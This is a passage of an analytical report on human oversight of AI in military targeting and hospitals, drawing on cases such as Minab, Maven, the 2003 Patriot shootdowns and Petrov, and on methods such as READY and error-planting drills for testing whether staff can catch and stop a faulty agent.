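The Pentagon had been building a system of checks meant to prevent strikes like the one in Minab. A 2022 plan set out 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon intended to place harm-prevention specialists inside targeting teams. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, was to train and advise them.

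The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. The Army also stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025.

In May, the Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), confirmed the general picture, finding that the department no longer had many of the people and tools meant to carry out its policy on civilian harm. Red teams independently challenge a plan, partly to avoid hitting the wrong target, and the Army had stopped funding instructors for them. The Under Secretary for Policy replied that the center was still operating with full-time staff, as the law requires, and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

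The inspector general's work ended in September 2025, five months before the strike, so it can't show that the cuts contributed. The entry on the school had also been wrong since at least 2016. It went uncorrected even when the center had 40 staff, at the start of 2025, although they may never have had a reason to look at this target. Officials cited by Bloomberg reportedly named staffing cuts as a cause, but the public accounts don't identify which of the lost staff would have checked the entry.

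The inspector general found that the committee in charge of the 2022 plan didn't settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then listed some owners only as "combatant commands", without saying which. The inspector general blamed such poor guidance for part of the plan's delay. The Joint Staff disputed this but sent no further evidence. This is an official finding that work stalls without a specific owner, though it concerns a policy programme rather than software.

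As staff left, the center developed an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians near a planned operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That speed could be very useful to a team of nine, but how often the assistant overlooks a school matters more, and The Intercept's account of the exercise doesn't include that figure.

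No one can judge the military's accuracy from its own count of investigations either. In May, Central Command's chief reported one active civilian casualty investigation, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions in the war. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents.

### Did Maven make strikes deadlier?

Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, began using AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage years before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examines Somalia, where American forces introduced the software in December 2017. Shabibi reports that harm to civilians rose afterwards, and found no evidence for advocates' claims that the software had made strikes safer or more accurate.

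The rise doesn't show that the software caused the deaths. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, that increase would have raised deaths by 80 percent. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but looser rules could raise it too.

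The opposite conclusion has the same problem. Maven could have made each strike a little safer while looser rules made each one much more dangerous, and total harm would still have risen. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the military keeps secret which strikes used the software. Until it releases that information, its claims that AI reduces harm deserve as much doubt as claims that AI increases it.

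The software's role is clearer in a single strike in Syria, during the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

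The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, during a raid, whether the people inside were dangerous. Even excellent accuracy figures for a detector don't measure how well people make that judgement.

### When a Patriot shoots at its own side

The Patriot air-defence system is closer to an AI agent than Maven is. In automatic mode it can identify a threat and fire without anyone approving the shot, although it follows fixed rules. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

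The first was a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British military's board of inquiry, the Patriot classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification request and received no valid reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet once its path changed.

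The board found several causes besides the software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had begun to keep their launchers on standby after the first accident. When an enemy missile seemed to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. On this account, the commander had meant only to prepare for a shot. Staff could make the same mistake with an AI agent's pause button if they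 don't know what the agent will do when they lift the pause.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot crews needed more control over the system, and noted that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that detected every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would still raise about as many false alarms as true ones. The crews' training would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation is dangerous and most alarms are real, but in Iraq friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

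John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests before the war had revealed the misclassifications, but that neither the software nor the training had dealt with them adequately.

These accidents complicate the Authority claim. The crew that fired on the Tornado could hold fire without permission, but doing so would have seemed likely to get them killed if the threat was real. Stopping therefore did not meet Leveson and colleagues' condition that it must leave things safe. A better view of the airspace would have helped this crew much more than extra authority.

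### An officer who doubted the computer

The best-known case of someone catching a military computer's error is from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently set off the warnings.

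Petrov later said he judged the alarm false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew from his work as an engineer that the system was new and imperfect. Most of this comes from interviews years afterwards, so his account may be tidier than his thinking at the time. He also did not control any weapons, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

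Petrov was right to doubt the software, but the commanders in CNN's account were wrong to dismiss it, so general advice to trust computers less, or to trust them more, would have helped in only one of these cases. A second source of evidence would have helped in both: Petrov had ground radar, and a satellite image from December 2025 could have provided a similar check for Minab. Those who fired on the Tornado had neither a full picture of the airspace nor time to ask for one.

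### What the Pentagon's rules require of people

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that can act without an operator. Scharre led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, and the Pentagon issued a revision on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

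Under the 2023 text, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care, and follow the laws of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Operators must have training and procedures that suit the weapon. Its controls must be easy for them to understand, show its status and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt an operator for further instructions.

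These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong with the Patriots, particularly the training and the confusing modes. But they don't require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. The directive sets no minimum crew size or decision time. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but defensive systems that an operator supervises, as a Patriot crew does, can be exempt.

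The directive also covers weapons, not software that recommends targets. At Minab, people apparently chose the target and the missiles flew where they were sent. The directive did not clearly oblige anyone to respond to a database warning about old information. That duty would have to come from the laws of war and the military's own procedures for checking targets.

### How the cases mark against the claims

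Military secrecy leaves many gaps in the evidence, so most of the marks are silent.

| Case | What the system did | Best source | Supports | Contradicts | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school, 2026 | Advised, and databases warned | Anonymous accounts | Workload | Warning route, if overriding a warning counts as answering it | The other seven |
| Maven in Syria and Somalia, from 2017 | Detected people and vehicles | Investigative journalism | None | None | All nine |
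| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Classified threats, and fired by itself in the second case | Official inquiry | Rehearsed stop, Near-miss | Authority | The other six |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Warned | The officer's own account | Skill | None | The other eight |

Minab supports the Workload claim only weakly. CNN's sources linked the unchecked entries to pressure for targets, but those sources are anonymous, and commanders willing to bypass warnings might have done so even with twice as many analysts. The pace of the strikes is also weak evidence by itself. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams were working at once, and staff had prepared some of the targets long before.

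The Near-miss mark for the Patriots relies on Hawley's statement that tests had revealed the fault. The Authority mark is the most doubtful, since crews can hardly use their authority to reject a mistake they haven't recognised. For the Soviet case, a sceptic could object that the Skill claim is about regular practice at the task without the satellites, which is different from Petrov's knowledge of them.

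The mark on the Warning route claim could change when the Pentagon publishes its report. If commanders had to give a reason before overriding the databases, the warning met both of the claim's conditions and still failed, which would put the claim in doubt. If one click removed the warning, or it never reached the person who approved the strike, the case would not test the claim.

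## How can an institution test its readiness before deployment?

An institution can judge its readiness by scoring documents and opinions, or by giving staff a faulty agent in a safe setting and measuring what they do. Scoring is cheaper, and most published methods rely on it. But an organisation can score highly even if its staff would miss most of the agent's errors.

### Scoring products, people and paperwork

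In August 2025 the US Defense Department adopted a nine-level scale of human readiness. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025) describes it as a companion to the technology readiness levels that NASA created in the 1970s. At levels 1 to 3, developers study a system's future users and set requirements. At levels 4 to 6 they try out designs and prototypes with users, and at levels 7 to 9 they test the finished system in real operations and keep monitoring how people perform with it.

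*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale by requiring an AI system to pass both a technical check and a human check at every level. Its example is an advisory system that ranks maintenance jobs. At level 5, the rankings must agree with experts' judgement, and maintenance staff test them on simulated work. At level 7, both checks use live records and include emergencies.

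The upper levels therefore involve watching what people do, and a hospital should ask its supplier for the results. But the level describes the product, so it doesn't show whether a particular hospital is ready to oversee it. A discharge agent could reach level 9 at a hospital with 17 reviewers and then be deployed at another that has only two.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, would also assess the users. They make human readiness one of five gates a military AI system must pass, so a good score on data can't make up for untrained operators. They accept that judging people's readiness can be subjective, and suggest training records, exercises, or simulations in which operators must respond correctly. I would give training records much less weight than the other two, because they mainly show who attended.

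*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "health check" with eight scales, each with five levels. It is based on interviews about AI in software engineering with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, energy and banking. On the oversight scale, staff at level 1 accept AI output without systematic review, staff at level 3 review it before anyone acts on it, and staff at level 5 set goals and limits and let the AI work with little supervision.

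Bosch and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes dangerous when it has more authority than the organisation's testing, data controls, technical barriers and human oversight can support. Safeguards beyond what that authority requires create unnecessary friction.

The organisations in the study normally had people review the AI's work before any action was taken, but many interviewees expected to move towards monitoring the AI and stepping in only occasionally. Most organisations were at the two lowest levels for preserving staff skills, and none was at the two highest. An interviewee at a bank described employees who had handed their thinking to AI and could no longer judge its output critically. If these accounts are typical, organisations are planning to rely on occasional intervention by staff who are becoming less able to intervene. The accounts are impressions, though, and nobody measured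 the employees' skills.

Hospital accreditation is already one kind of readiness check. *How hospital accreditation requirements bridge enablers for AI readiness* (Bellei, Debon and colleagues, 2026) compares Brazil's accreditation manual with a list of things that help or hinder AI in hospitals, and finds many overlaps. For example, accredited hospitals must have a plan for identifying and treating risks, and the committees that do this could also watch for a decline in an AI system's performance. Hospitals must also identify what training staff need. These requirements give an accredited hospital somewhere to send a report about a faulty agent, but they don't ensure that anyone will notice the fault.

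England's health service has commissioned a checklist for individual AI tools. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping Safer AI Adoption*, an organisation lists the harms a tool could cause, records its existing controls and looks for gaps. Assessing each tool is more useful than giving a whole hospital one score, because a hospital may be ready for an agent that books visits but not for one that changes drug doses.

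### Does any score predict fewer failures?

No one appears to have shown that any of these scores predicts fewer failures with AI agents. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that their approach still needs robust evidence of effects such as fewer human errors. Bosch and colleagues state that their model doesn't predict outcomes. Bellei and colleagues leave a comparison of accredited and non-accredited hospitals to future research. The English checklist's developers are validating it with a survey and interviews, which can show whether staff think it is sensible but not whether it prevents harm.

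Matching a maturity model to past incidents doesn't settle the question either, as *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) notes about its own cases. The paper proposes such a model for AI that employees bring to work.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) tested a maturity model in 1,000 simulated runs. Organisations that followed the paper's own governance scheme reached the second level in about a fifth of runs, and those that followed either of two simpler schemes never did. This result follows largely from how the researchers defined the level, because each simpler scheme lacked something the level required, such as fast withdrawal of an agent's login, and so could not have reached it.

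The best evidence for using a questionnaire is that higher scores on the Safety Organizing Scale are linked to fewer medication errors, but this finding did not involve AI.

A test that uses planted errors has produced a stronger result. Hospitals in the United States can enter simulated patients and dangerous medicine orders into their own prescribing software to see whether it warns them. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* says the test's designers based the orders on real incidents in which patients suffered serious harm or died. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* cites a study by Leung and colleagues in which each 5 percent increase in the score was associated with 43 percent fewer preventable drug injuries.

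That figure is probably too large to be the effect of the software alone. If the same reduction held over four such increases, injuries would fall by 89 percent. Hospitals with better software may also have more pharmacists or more careful doctors. The test also measures whether the software gives a warning, not whether anyone heeds it. Still, a score based on realistic dangerous cases has at least been compared with harm to patients, unlike the AI readiness scores.

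### How READY qualifies an agent and its reviewers

READY, a method that Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI published in September 2026, assesses an agent together with the people who check it. Scale AI sells hospital applications, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers judge agents. The team tried out the method's three phases on 750 clinical audit questions.

In the first phase, each agent answers every question and states how confident it is, and the researchers compare its answers with reference answers. In the second, they use half the questions to choose a confidence threshold. The organisation will accept answers above the threshold and send the rest to a clinician. They choose the threshold that requires the least review while keeping the share of correct final answers at least five percentage points above the target, as a safety margin.

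In the third phase, the researchers fix the threshold and apply it to the other 375 questions. Let *c* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that clinicians resolve correctly. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

For Claude Sonnet 5, 70.4 percent of answers needed no review, and about 84 percent of those were correct. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90 percent of the remaining cases right, which gives an overall reliability of 85.6 percent.

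An arrangement passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target, so one whose true reliability fell short would pass at most about one time in 20. At a target of 76 percent, GLM-5.2 failed because its lower bound was 72.5 percent, even though its estimate was 76.2 percent. The other 15 systems passed, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. Across the full range of targets, 95 percent of the chosen thresholds passed with the safety margin and 46 percent without it.

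The 90 percent figure for clinicians is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate what share of the cases they receive reviewers would have to resolve for each system to pass: 68 percent for Sonnet 5, 81 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna.

Suppose half the cases sent to clinicians contain a wrong answer. Clinicians who correct 70 percent of those and leave the sound answers alone resolve 85 percent of cases, which is too few for GPT-5.6-Luna to pass. If they correct only 39 percent, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, they resolve about 70 percent. Only three of the 16 systems, including Sonnet 5, would then pass, all of them narrowly.

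The assumption that clinicians are 90 percent accurate also limits what the arrangement can achieve. A target of 76 percent leaves almost a quarter of audits wrong, but at a target of 85 percent every system needed clinicians to review more than 90 percent of cases. This is partly because the method adds a margin to the target, which raises the threshold to 90 percent, the same as the clinicians' assumed accuracy.

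The trial also covered only finished answers that someone could accept or check. The method can in principle handle people interrupting an agent while it is working, but the researchers haven't yet tested that at scale. A hospital has to run a drill to find out how its own reviewers perform and whether they can stop the agent.

### A drill with 60 planted errors

Before deploying the discharge agent that performs 2,000 actions a day, for example, the hospital runs a test copy on old cases until it has produced 3,000 actions, and changes 60 of them into errors. Ten reviewers check all 3,000 at three minutes each, which takes 150 hours in total, or two and a half six-hour days per reviewer. The planted errors can't reach patients because the copy isn't connected to the real records.

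If the true miss rate is 5 percent, staff have about a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 errors. A perfect score therefore indicates, with 95 percent confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 5 percent. The table gives the ranges for other results.

| Errors missed out of 60 | Best estimate of the miss rate | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Below about 5% |
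| 3 | 5% | 1% to 14% |
| 6 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 18 | 30% | 19% to 43% |

If the agent makes 20 errors a day and staff check everything, three misses in the drill suggest that staff will miss one error a day, but the true number could be nearly three. To show that staff miss fewer than 1 percent of errors, the institution would have to plant 299 errors and staff would have to catch them all.

These ranges assume that each planted error is a separate test. Sixty copies of the same missing walker would mostly show whether staff notice missing walkers. The hospital should also check which reviewer missed each error. Three misses spread over three reviewers may be bad luck, but if one reviewer made all three and saw only six errors, that reviewer missed half of them.

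Many hospitals will use software to choose which of an agent's actions people check. A drill at these hospitals has to plant errors before the software makes its choice, and count any error the software doesn't pass on as a miss. If the software passes on 60 percent of the errors and reviewers catch 70 percent of those, the hospital catches 42 percent. If the drill had given the errors directly to reviewers, the measured catch rate would have been 70 percent.

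The planted errors should include small ones with serious results, such as one wrong digit in a house number. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who checked an agent's work using a detailed log of its steps missed such errors. Real mistakes from the agent's trial run are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

False alarms also matter. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the correct assessments. At those rates, the hospital's reviewers would catch 26 of the 60 planted errors and raise about 290 false alarms, or 11 for every error caught. The experts also often seemed to recognise a bad assessment without changing their own rating, so the drill should count an error as caught only when someone corrects it.

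Recording how reviewers go wrong helps an institution decide what to fix. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues saw people run only generic checks, fail to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread evidence they already had. A reviewer who never opens the physiotherapist's note may need a better screen, but one who misunderstands it needs training.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

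A second exercise tests whether staff can stop the agent. At a time only the testers know, the test copy starts sending equipment to patients' old addresses. The testers record when someone notices, when that person reaches somebody who can act, when the agent stops and when staff have found all the wrong orders. These times show which part of the delay to fix.

A single successful drill on a weekday morning proves little. Even if staff stop the agent within ten minutes in all ten of ten drills, they could still be too slow about a quarter of the time. Some drills should take place at night and at weekends, when the owner is at home and the deputy may never have used the controls. In a few, the agent or the program that monitors it should go silent, because people can easily mistake silence for a sign that all is well, as they did when the alarms froze in Ohio.

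In the third exercise, staff work a full shift without the agent. They arrange every discharge by hand while the testers count late departures, missing equipment and the work left for the next shift. Before deployment this should go well, because staff still do the job by hand every day, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline. The hospital should repeat the exercise six months after launch, when some staff will be out of practice and others will never have done the work without the agent. If the second shift goes much worse, the hospital has become less able to switch the agent off.

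### What a good result can't show

A drill will probably overstate how well staff catch errors, because people usually try harder when they know they are being tested, and each error is easier to find when a drill contains more of them than normal work. The hospital can reduce this problem by telling staff that drills will happen without saying when, and by continuing to plant a few errors after launch, with a block that stops them before they take effect. It should still treat the drill's catch rate as closer to the best staff can do than to what they will do on a busy day.

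A drill also covers only the faults that its designers thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. It adds that testing such behaviour thoroughly costs more than most organisations can afford. The 5 percent limit after a perfect score applies to errors like the 60 planted ones and is little guide to a fault that nobody has seen before. The timed stop is more useful here because many different faults require halting the agent.

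Test results also become outdated when the system changes. An engineer interviewed by Bosch and colleagues described a team that gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop.

READY has sensible rules for when to retest. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the hospital can recalculate from its old records. If the agent, its tools or the mix of patients changes materially, the hospital has to run the cases again. Deciding what counts as material is harder, and Yalim and Handley admit that their threshold for a "significant" update is subjective. A full drill after every monthly update would take 1,800 hours a year, more than one full-time reviewer works. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a stored set of cases after each update,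 and to repeat the full drill if the agent makes new kinds of mistakes or its confidence predicts mistakes less reliably.

No study cited here shows that institutions that do well in such drills go on to have fewer accidents with agents. Drills are more convincing than a maturity level because they measure what an institution needs its staff to do, but that doesn't prove that they work.

### From results to permissions

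Drill results are most useful if the institution uses them to decide what the agent may do. The table shows how this could work for the discharge agent. The thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Results needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Write plans for staff to carry out | Acceptable accuracy on old cases |
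| Ask | Carry out each step once a person approves it | Upper end of the miss range below 25%, with few enough false alarms to handle |
| Act on small matters | Book and change visits and equipment without approval | Upper end below 15%, ten timed stops within the limit, and a safe shift without the agent |
| Act more widely | Also arrange transport and nursing-home places | Upper end below 5% for serious errors, and three months at the previous stage without a serious miss |

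The thresholds apply to the upper end of the range rather than the best estimate, much as READY uses its lower bound. Three misses out of 60 would barely qualify the agent to act on small matters. To act more widely, it would need no misses on 60 serious errors.

Each stage needs its own drill, because a reviewer who is good at approving plans may be too slow at checking one that is already in force. As in Browne and Bailey's proposal, the hospital shouldn't average the results, because excellent error-spotting doesn't help much if nobody can switch the agent off.

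The agent should also drop back one permission stage automatically after a material update, a failed drill or the departure of several trained reviewers, and stay there until new results justify the higher stage. This encourages the supplier to announce updates early and the hospital to keep its reviewers.

### Who should run the test?

Neither the agent's owner nor its supplier should run or mark the drill. The independent analyst who retests the agent after updates is a better choice. Case managers should help write the planted errors, because they know which mistakes look plausible and which hurt patients, but those who help can't then take part as reviewers. The supplier shouldn't see the planted cases in advance, since it could adjust the agent or its warnings to suit them.

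A small hospital may have no such analyst. An outside body could run the test instead, as the Leapfrog Group does with the prescribing test for hospitals across the country. A regional health authority or a group of utilities could maintain a shared bank of errors and lend out testers. An armed force could use a red team from another command, if one still exists.

The results should go to the committee that sets the agent's permissions and to the reviewers themselves. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, staff will learn to reject anything doubtful during a drill, and the catch rate will rise without anyone becoming better at the job.
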